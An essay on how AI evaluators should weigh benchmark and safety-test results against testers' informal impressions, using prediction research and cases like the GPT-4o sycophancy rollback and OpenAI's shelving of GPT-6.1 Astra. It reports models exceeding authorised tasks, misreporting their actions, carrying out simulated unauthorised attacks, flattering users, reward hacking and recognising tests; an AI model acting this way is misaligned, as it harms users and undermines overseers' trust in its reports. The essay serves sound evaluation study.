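# How AI evaluators should weigh published benchmark and safety results against informal judgement

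## What evaluators have to weigh, and how the evidence comes into conflict

AI evaluation is the practice of finding out what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether it is safe enough for a given use. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Many also spend time talking to it or ask specialists for their opinion of it. The formal work produces *published results*, which are benchmark scores, safety tests and studies whose method and outcome others can examine. Talking to the system and consulting specialists produce *informal judgement*, a conclusion that someone draws from experience with a system or a field, without a fixed procedure or scoring rule. When the two disagree, someone has to decide which to follow.

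### Who evaluates, and what depends on it

Companies that build AI models do much of the testing themselves. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes this at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 sets out one such process. Specialist teams test the model and write up their findings, a separate team criticises the write-up, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide which safeguards the model needs.

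Outside evaluators include nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities, and companies such as Gray Swan. They bring specialised knowledge and some distance from the developer, but they often work in a hurry. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. The voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

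Governments run their own evaluation institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) spent a week testing what help Claude Opus 4.6 might give biology experts in a national security context. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulation of work inside an AI company to see how a model behaves when it assists with safety research, as its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes. Taiwan has had an AI Evaluation Center since 2023.

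The most visible decision that depends on evaluators' findings is whether to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Evaluators' findings also guide the choice of safeguards. For example, if a model looks very capable at hacking, its developer may train it to decline certain requests from the general public.

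A gain of a couple of percentage points on a well-known benchmark can also persuade customers to try a model, according to NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*. The European Union's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use third-party evaluators, and NPR found no law anywhere that requires it. California passed a transparency law for frontier AI, SB 53, in 2025, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements it will affect AI governance well beyond California.

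Anthropic wrote in a post that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

### Published results

The most familiar kind of evidence is the *benchmark score*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so evaluators can give different systems the same test. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, has 89 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on each task 15 times, and it passed 65.4% of the attempts.

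A *safety test* measures how a system behaves, or how well its safeguards hold, more than how much it can do. One example is a test for reward hacking, where a system exploits a weakness in how its work is graded to get a good mark without doing the job. Gray Swan (2026) tested a range of models for this and reported the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%, for five models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

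In *red-teaming*, testers try to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questioning, or look for the worst a malicious user could do with it. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to test how much Claude Opus 4.6 could help with biological weapons. They found it useful for summarising literature and producing ideas quickly, but poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

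A *controlled trial with people* compares what people achieve with and without a system. Evaluators call the difference "uplift". Anthropic split twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology into two groups, one with Claude and one with only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to plan novel biological work. The group with Claude scored about twice as high, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

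People's opinions enter at least two of these. The biology trial depended on graders, and red-teaming depends on the skill and imagination of the red team. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described red-teaming as "more art than science" because it had no standard process. Such work counts as a published result because the evaluator reports who did what and what they found, so readers can see where judgement came in and dispute it.

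### Informal judgement

The simplest form of informal judgement is hands-on testing, or the "vibe check". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that experienced staff spend significant time with each new model before launch to get a feel for how it behaves in practice. Before an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some of these testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

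A *specialist's opinion* rests on knowledge of a field or a method. Anthropic once tested its models for social bias on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Some models scored 0, and the staff were pleased. Then one of the test's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they were not.

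A *staff survey* collects the opinions of people who use the system at work. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could, with some months of better tooling, replace an entry-level researcher.

A *general impression from use* is looser still. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 carried little risk of automating research. It lists as evidence both test results and "general impressions" of the model formed while the public was using it.

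Informal judgement gained ground partly because people lost faith in benchmark scores. NLP News describes how benchmark questions got into the text used to train models, and how developers tuned models to do well on the popular tests, until researchers fell back on their own sense of a model's "vibe". The newsletter also describes Chatbot Arena, a public website that falls between informal judgement and benchmark testing. It shows users answers from two unnamed models, asks which they prefer, and combines tens of thousands of these votes into a ranking. Each vote is as subjective as a vibe check, but a fixed procedure collects and counts the votes, and the ranking is published. A staff survey is a similar case, because the count may be public even though each answer is a hunch.

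### Thresholds, and what a test can rule out

Many of the hardest disagreements concern a *threshold*, a level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will act, for example by adding safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. If a model crosses it, Anthropic must write a case showing how it has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. No single test can measure such a broad ability, so evaluators use narrower tests as stand-ins and set a cut-off score for each.

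A *rule-out* is a finding that a system does not reach a threshold. If a model fails a task that any system past the threshold could do, it is not past the threshold. If it succeeds, the test can no longer rule the ability out, but Anthropic states that success does not show that the model has crossed the threshold. Showing that requires a "rule-in" test with a higher bar, and even then the company's leaders make the final decision based on all the evidence.

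On a pair of Anthropic's virology tasks, a score under 50% rules out a level of concern, a score over 80% counts as evidence for ruling it in, and anything in between calls for more evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one task and 90% on the other.

Test results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a system's best performance. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that nobody found the right way to ask. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 speed up a piece of low-level computer code, and estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about 8 hours of human effort and a 300-fold speed-up about 40. The model reached at most 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), but 427-fold with an experimental one. Depending on the scaffold, the same model either fell just short of a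 day's human work or exceeded a full week's, so a finding that a model lacks an ability is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it.

A test is *saturated* when systems score so high on it that it no longer separates them or rules anything out. NLP News, which counts a benchmark as saturated once models do better than people, notes that a classic test of reading handwritten digits lasted more than twenty years, while two later language tests lasted one or two. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests and most of its automated tests of AI research ability. When a test meant to rule out a dangerous ability is saturated, it leaves open whether the system has that ability. Evaluators then have to build a harder test, treat the threshold as possibly crossed, or ask people what they think.

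Developers usually report all this in a *system card*, a document published with a model that sets out its tests, safeguards and conclusions. Some run to hundreds of pages, but even a long card can leave out what a reader needs to check a result. NPR reports that developers sometimes give few details of how they arrived at their figures. Tang (2026), who has worked on Taiwan's evaluation centre, adds in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders cannot confirm that the system tested is the one they are using.

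### Where the evidence conflicts

An *override* is a decision that goes against what a published result alone would imply. In an *override toward caution*, evaluators treat a system as riskier than its published results suggest, and in an *override toward reassurance*, they treat it as safer. The table covers both, as well as the case where two published results conflict.

| Conflict | What an override would do | Cost if the decision is wrong | Example |
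|---|---|---|---|
| Good results, worried testers | Override toward caution: delay the release or add safeguards | A useful system arrives late or with needless limits | GPT-4o update, April 2025 (OpenAI released it) |
| Alarming results, reassured experts | Override toward reassurance: go ahead as if below the threshold | A dangerous system goes out with too few safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 and AI research, February 2026 (Anthropic judged it below the threshold) |
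| Two published results disagree | Any decision goes against one of them | Either of the above | Claude Opus 4.6 and virology, February 2026 |

The word "alarming" in the second row could mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the cut-offs on most of its AI research tests, so those tests could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold, but they didn't show that it had. The reassurance came from judgement instead. That will look like a bold override of the test results to someone who treats a passed rule-out test as close to proof of the ability, but like a way of filling a gap to someone who treats it as inconclusive.

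Two virology results for Claude Opus 4.6 conflict, and the scores alone don't settle which should count for more. On SecureBio's multiple-choice test of virology knowledge, the model scored 48.3%, while human experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic also ran a trial in which people with doctoral-level expertise used the model to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures out of 18, well above the 1.8 below which Anthropic would have treated the capability as a serious possibility.

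*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), a biochemist's essay on safety tests, recommends asking what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. It gives the example that many people who cannot name the capital of Laos would pick Vientiane from a list of four cities, so the two question formats give different kinds of evidence about what someone knows. Similarly, picking out correct statements about viruses is different from helping a person through a long piece of laboratory planning.

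Anthropic relied on the trials and the expert red-teaming because its automated tests were largely saturated. That was a defensible judgement, but the trial had weaknesses too. Participants had three days, while those in the previous model's round had four and made fewer critical failures. Anthropic says such differences in conditions may explain some of the gap. An evaluator working only from published results may therefore still need judgement to decide which ones are relevant.

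People who have thought about these conflicts hold roughly four views. The first is that published results should decide, except where a rule the evaluator set in advance requires otherwise. The second is that experienced testers should be able to overrule good results when something about a system seems wrong to them. The third is more restrictive: informal judgement can raise concern about a system but never lower it. The fourth is that neither kind of evidence has automatic priority, and evaluators should weigh everything together in one written argument that others can check.

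## The view that published results should decide unless a rule set in advance says otherwise

People who hold this view want evaluators to settle, before they test a model, what each possible result will mean for the decision, and then to act on the result they get. Evaluators still need judgement beforehand to choose the tests and set the thresholds. Under this view, once the scores are in, nobody may override them unless the evaluators described that kind of exception in advance. The best support for this comes from psychology, where researchers have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas for about a century.

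### What the prediction studies found

The psychologist Paul Meehl asked in his classic book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) whether experts or formulas better predict people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole, when both have the same information. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl define clinical prediction as relying on informal thought and sometimes on discussion with others. That is close to what AI evaluators do when they form an impression of a model. Mechanical prediction uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation.

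The formulas could be very crude. In the earliest study that Meehl found, the sociologist Ernest Burgess looked at parole in Illinois in the 1920s. He listed 21 factors, such as a man's age, his type of offence and whether he had held a job, and gave each man a point for every favourable factor. Recht (2025) retells the results in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Their predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for the points. Their predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the points. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess's method gave a prediction for every man.

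In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that a formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights. The admissions committee in his department at the University of Oregon rated applicants for graduate study, and the faculty later rated how well the students had done. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Dawes then put each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them with equal weights. That sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's ratings.

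The committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students, but Dawes found the same pattern elsewhere. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes in four studies, including the Oregon one. For the random weights, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan drew 10,000 sets for each study, fixing only the direction so that a better test score always counted in a person's favour.

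| What people tried to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the studies of human health and behaviour, which covered 136 predictions by Recht's count. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A later review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which Recht also summarises, covered 48 predictions. The formula did better in 52% of them, the expert did better in 10%, and the two were roughly level in the rest. This research supports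 the claim that formulas usually match or beat experts, but not the stronger claim that formulas always do better.

### Why simple rules tend to win

Dawes thought people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then untreatable. They rated each biopsy on nine features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the nine features did predict survival.

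Expert judgement goes wrong partly because it is inconsistent. An expert may give a factor a lot of weight on Monday and very little on Friday, or react to something irrelevant. Researchers can measure this by building a formula that imitates an expert's typical judgements and applies the same weights every time. In one study of psychiatric diagnosis, such formulas did better than 26 of the 29 clinicians they imitated, even though they were based only on the clinicians' own judgements.

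Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, discuss research that splits experts' judgements into a part that a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce, a steady remainder that presumably contains their intuition, and random variation. Only the first part was related to actual outcomes. This is evidence against the reply experts may give, that their skill lies in seeing patterns no formula captures.

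There is also a mathematical reason, which Recht sets out in general form. Take all the prisoners with the same record, and suppose that a share *q* of them reoffend. A forecaster gives each of them the same probability *p* of reoffending. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, charges the forecaster (1 − *p*)² for each prisoner who reoffends and *p*² for each one who doesn't. The average error is then:

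*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), so the average error is lowest when *p* equals *q*, the group's actual rate. Any other forecast adds (*p* − *q*)² to the error. An expert can beat the group rate only with information that splits the group into people with different risks.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that experts sometimes have such information. In his example, a statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should lower the forecast to nearly zero. The broken leg is rare and decisive, and other people can confirm it.

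For a yes-or-no question, overriding a rule improves accuracy only if the rule is wrong more than half the time in the cases people choose to override. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but most hunches probably don't. If a rule is right 70% of the time and someone reverses it in three cases out of ten, chosen at random, accuracy falls to 58%.

People who are free to depart from a rule tend to do so too often. In one experiment, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to pick the winner of a baseball award from pairs of candidates. They truthfully told everyone that picking the player whose team had finished higher would be right 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less. On average, both groups did worse than if they had always followed it. Dawes and colleagues report a similar result for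 psychiatric diagnosis, but acknowledge that researchers have tested this in only a few settings.

Exceptions can also look more special than they are. Dawes once set a minimum score for applicants to his department and told the rest of the admissions committee that they would see only people who had met it. He then secretly included applicants below the minimum who seemed to him to have some particular strength. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have any chance of a place. For each one, somebody above the minimum had a comparable strength.

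Dawes's psychological explanation is that people remember the times when someone beat the formula and forget the times when the formula was right. He also knew of a hospital that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had ever done better. Meehl's answer to the expert who feels surer this time was "Why should we care whether you think this one is different". He wanted to know how often the expert's earlier feelings of this kind had been right.

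### Fixing the threshold before the test

In AI, the nearest thing to Meehl's formula is an *if-then commitment*, a developer's promise to take a certain step if a model shows a certain ability. Anthropic's threshold for automating a junior researcher's job is one example.

The main reason to fix the threshold before testing is that people look harder for faults in results they dislike. Suppose a developer will have to delay a release if a model scores over 80% on a test, and the model scores 82%. Staff may well find that some questions were ambiguous or that the conditions were unrealistic, and they may be right. But if the model had scored 78%, probably nobody would have looked. The errors left uncorrected will then mostly favour release, even if everyone involved is honest. A threshold fixed in advance also lets outsiders see whether the developer kept its word.

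Such a rule has to cover awkward results, or judgement comes back in through the gaps. Anthropic's two virology cut-offs, for example, don't settle what to do when a model lands between them on one task and above both on the other, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. A stricter rule for the same two tasks, with an override clause, might read as follows:

> If the model scores over 80% on either task, we will add the stronger safeguards before release. If it scores under 50% on both, we will release it with the standard safeguards. In every other case we will add the stronger safeguards and keep them until further tests settle whether they are needed. The release board may depart from these rules only if testers ran the wrong version of the model, the scoring software marked answers wrongly, the answers had appeared in the model's training data, or a documented incident contradicts the score. A general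 impression that the model is safe or dangerous is not a sufficient reason. If the board departs from the rules, it must publish its reason before release and arrange a new test within 30 days.

This hypothetical example shows how the broken-leg exception could work in AI evaluation. Each permitted reason is a fact that someone outside the team could check. The clause applies to overrides in both directions, and an override lasts only until the new test.

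One objection is that nobody can list in advance every fact that should override the published results. Meehl's table had no entry for broken legs, and an AI evaluator could come across something just as decisive and unexpected. The developer could allow for this by adding one more reason to the rule, "any other fact of similar weight", on condition that an independent evaluator agrees that it is a fact and that it matters. That brings back some judgement, but the independent evaluator has less to gain from the release than the developer does.

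Another drawback is that developers set thresholds when they know least about the model. Under this view, they could correct a bad threshold for the next model but not for the one they have just tested. That may be hard to stick to in a field that changes so quickly, and Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds in 2026.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in Free Press Journal, calls the decision a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds.

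Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. But it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI therefore had to weigh greater persistence against staying within instructions. Rai reports that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done.

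This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on bad test results when it has commercial reasons not to, but weaker evidence for rules fixed in advance. In the remarks that Rai quotes, Jain doesn't explain where the bar was or whether OpenAI had set it before the tests. Her mention of a trade-off suggests that people weighed the gains against the problems, and the same process could have led OpenAI to release the model. Outsiders also can't examine the two evaluations, so these aren't published results in the full sense.

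A simple rule against releasing a model that does worse than its predecessor on tests of authorisation or honesty could have led to the same decision. If OpenAI had published that rule in the summer, anyone could have checked the decision against it. The outcome would still depend on which tests the rule covered. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. A rule that included those simulations might have prevented the release of GPT-6 Astra too.

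### How well the argument carries over to AI

Meehl compared experts and formulas that had the same information, but informal testers of AI systems often know things that the published results don't cover. In the few medical studies where experts did better, the doctors had usually examined the patient while the formula had only the records. Someone who has used a model for weeks may have a similar advantage.

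Dawes and colleagues reply that formulas have often predicted better than experts who knew more. In a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania, the interviewers had met the prisoners and seen their records, but their ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with what happened over the next year. A formula using three facts from the records reached 0.22, which is still weak. They also reply that evaluators can add what the experts noticed to the formula. An early scoring system for intensive care patients did worse than a doctor at the bedside, but a later version did better than doctors at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. AI evaluators could likewise ask testers to rate a model on fixed questions, such as how often it flattered them, and decide beforehand what rating would delay a release.

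The prediction studies also had known outcomes. Burgess could find out which men had reoffended, but AI evaluators may never learn whether a model was dangerous. If a developer adds safeguards because of an alarming score and nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have worked or the model may have been harmless without them. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, neglects it, gets a poor tip and concludes that he was right.

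The researchers also had many similar cases. Dawes estimates that fitted weights do better than equal ones once there are 15 or 20 cases for each factor. By that estimate, an evaluator fitting weights to ten tests would need at least 150 models with known outcomes, but a developer may release only a handful of major models a year.

Conditions in AI also change quickly. Recht points out that statistical rules become outdated when the people they describe change. Technology companies therefore retrain their prediction systems constantly, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. In AI, a test that distinguishes the models of one generation may be too easy to distinguish those of the next.

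Defenders of fixed rules can answer that missing feedback hurts judgement at least as much as it hurts rules, because experts develop reliable intuitions by finding out when they were wrong. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson that Dawes cites, people learned to estimate the value of shapes from their size, eccentricity and shade, seeing the correct answer after every attempt. Their estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values, while an equal-weight formula reached 0.97. If people do worse than a simple formula even with immediate feedback, there is little reason to expect them to beat it without any. Recht, who is much more critical of formulas, agrees that when new cases are completely unlike past ones, neither the expert nor the formula can predict reliably.

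Equal weights don't require data on past outcomes either. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a new type of bullet, and their opponents argued that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers which qualities mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the qualities, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker than the existing one and less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it. AI evaluators could use the same method, with the public or a regulator choosing which qualities matter and specialists rating each model on them.

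This reply works well against the idea that judgement should win whenever feedback is missing, but it doesn't show that the rule will be right. Equal weights work only if evaluators know whether a higher score on each measure means more or less danger. That is fairly safe to assume for a test of dangerous knowledge, because knowing more about viruses is unlikely to make a model less dangerous. Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret, because a low rate of deception may mean that a model is honest or that it recognised the test. Fixed thresholds therefore seem more defensible for capabilities than for good behaviour, even setting aside the flaws in particular benchmarks.

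Recht's deeper objection is that Meehl rigged the comparison by scoring everyone on averages. A rule that is right about most models could still be wrong about the one that causes a disaster. The defenders can account for this by scoring some errors as worse than others. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 99 times as bad as adding needless ones, the evaluator should add safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. But someone still has to estimate that probability, and a new kind of danger has no past cases to base the estimate on.

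For some outcomes, evaluators could start such a record now. Dawes advised clinicians to write down their predictions about their own patients, so that they couldn't remember only the successes. An AI developer could likewise record two forecasts of how often a model will exceed its instructions, one based on its tests and one from its staff. Unlike a catastrophe, this may happen often enough with a widely used model for the developer to learn within months which forecast was closer.

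## The view that experienced testers may overrule good results

Experienced testers sometimes notice a problem that nobody has written a test for. Some evaluators would let testers' doubts delay or stop a release even when the system's scores are good. A very good example in support of this view is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update although some of its own testers had misgivings, and withdrew it within days.

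### Four checks on one update

The update made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how the company chose this version, drawing on their New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Staff called the eventual winner HH.

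One of the four parts of OpenAI's review process was *offline evaluations*, which tested a model on fixed sets of questions, without live users, in areas like maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI says the results generally looked good, especially on behaviour. But none of these tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already ruled out flattering users.

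The misgivings came from the *expert spot checks*, the "vibe checks" by experienced staff. Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style.

*Safety evaluations* mostly looked for direct harm that a malicious user could do, and also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A bad result on them could block a launch. OpenAI's review doesn't give HH's scores, but HH had reached the final handful partly because of them. A model that flatters well-meaning people could easily pass tests like these.

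Finally, OpenAI ran a *small A/B test*, in which a few users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer and how much they use the product. The users liked HH, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return to it daily.

Three of the four checks looked good, but the evidence for HH was weaker than that suggests. None of the three tested for flattery, and the A/B test probably rewarded it, because people like being flattered. OpenAI had also started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so HH had been trained on preferences similar to those the A/B test measured. Picking the users' favourite from several candidates would also have favoured flattery. A model that flattered people was about as likely to do well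 in the A/B test as one that helped them, so the good result did little to answer the testers' doubts.

### Why the launch went ahead

OpenAI describes the decision as whether to hold back an update with positive results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Under that framing, the testers had to prove that their concerns outweighed the positive results, and they couldn't. The company launched the update because users who had tried the model responded well.

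Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks AI researchers naturally favour measurements over informal judgement. Their main skill is raising scores on good benchmarks, and before a release they may have hundreds of measurements to check, so they can easily start to believe that the measurements cover everything. OpenAI's procedures also favoured measurements, since a failed safety test could block a launch but a doubt about personality could not. There was commercial pressure too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside the company.

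The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began reverting to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

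In its fuller review, OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other checks. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, instead emphasised in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company hadn't run the right tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

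If Adler is right, someone who wants published results to decide can accept the whole story and conclude that OpenAI should have filled a gap in its tests. A sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem with HH.

But someone has to find a gap in the tests before anyone can fill it, and in this case only the testers reacted to the problem. The next unexpected fault will also be one that nobody has a test for. I think that is the best argument for giving testers some power to overrule good results.

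### What the testers had noticed

The testers' warning was less clear than the story suggests. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

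Both accounts could be true. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and they could have done so in a chat channel without reporting it in a launch review. But it matters whether the decision-makers heard "the tone has changed" or "the model flatters people". Some of the reporters' sources were anonymous, and OpenAI was describing its own mistake, which would look worse if the warning had been specific.

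On OpenAI's account, the testers correctly sensed a problem but identified it only roughly. If the company had acted on a complaint about tone, it might have made the model less gushing without making it any less willing to encourage a bad decision. A feeling that a model is "off" is also hard to check, because it doesn't predict anything the model will do.

I don't think this justifies OpenAI's decision to set the feeling aside. It treated the decision as a choice between launching and not launching, but it could have taken a few days to find out what the testers meant. It could have asked each of them for the conversations that bothered them and looked for a pattern. Then it could have written 50 prompts that a flattering assistant and an honest one would answer differently, such as a weak business plan or a one-sided account of a quarrel, and compared the old and new models' answers. The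 delay would have done little harm, since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't planned to announce it.

The more disruptive it would be to act on a judgement, the more specific the judgement should therefore be. A vague doubt that several experienced testers share is enough to delay an update for a few days while someone investigates. If the investigator finds nothing, the launch can go ahead. To stop a release for longer, the testers should be able to make a claim that other people can confirm, such as "when a user describes a bad plan, the new model praises it more often than the old one did".

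Jessica (2025), in the statistics blog post *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, gives a reason not to demand much more than that at the start. She criticises OpenAI for treating a model's personality as separate from its safety, but also points out that the effects of a change in tone are harder to predict than the effects of supplying specific harmful information. Early warnings about behaviour are therefore likely to be vague, even when they are right.

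### The rule OpenAI adopted, and whether it has used it

After the episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like A ...". It said it would formally treat problems with hallucination (making things up), deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, and would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model first in an "alpha" phase.

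OpenAI's commitment gives testers more influence but not a veto. OpenAI didn't say how many testers have to object, how sure they must be or who decides. Managers could hear the same vague complaint again, weigh it against good scores and launch, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they had broken the commitment. A stronger rule would let a shared objection stand until the people who wanted to launch had explained what was behind it.

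The version that OpenAI went back to, a March update called GG, also had problems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the "last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because the company didn't want to lose the update's gains in maths, science and coding. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. None of this breaks the new rule, but OpenAI will have to follow it under that kind of pressure.

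In 2026 OpenAI held models back several times, mostly because of bad or worrying results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed work on Astra after internal evaluations left it unable to rule out critical cyber capabilities, as its safety framework required. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the closest case. Staff with limited access to a long-running model saw unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed, and the company paused access until it had built new tests and safeguards. Experience with the model did outweigh the existing tests. But the staff had seen particular actions that they could describe and reproduce in a test, which is much stronger evidence than a feeling, and the model was in internal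 use, so there was no public launch to block.

There seems to be no public case of OpenAI blocking a launch because testers disliked a model that had scored well. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company has little reason to announce a week's delay to a routine update. OpenAI could settle the question by recording such delays in its release notes.

### What vibe-testing picks up

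The GPT-4o story is a single case, but a survey bears on the broader claim that hands-on testing picks up things benchmarks miss. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited on social media, nearly all of them AI specialists or other technical people. 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared models' answers side by side. When they judged an answer, 92% looked at whether it was correct, 59% at whether it was clear and 41% at whether it suited the way they worked.

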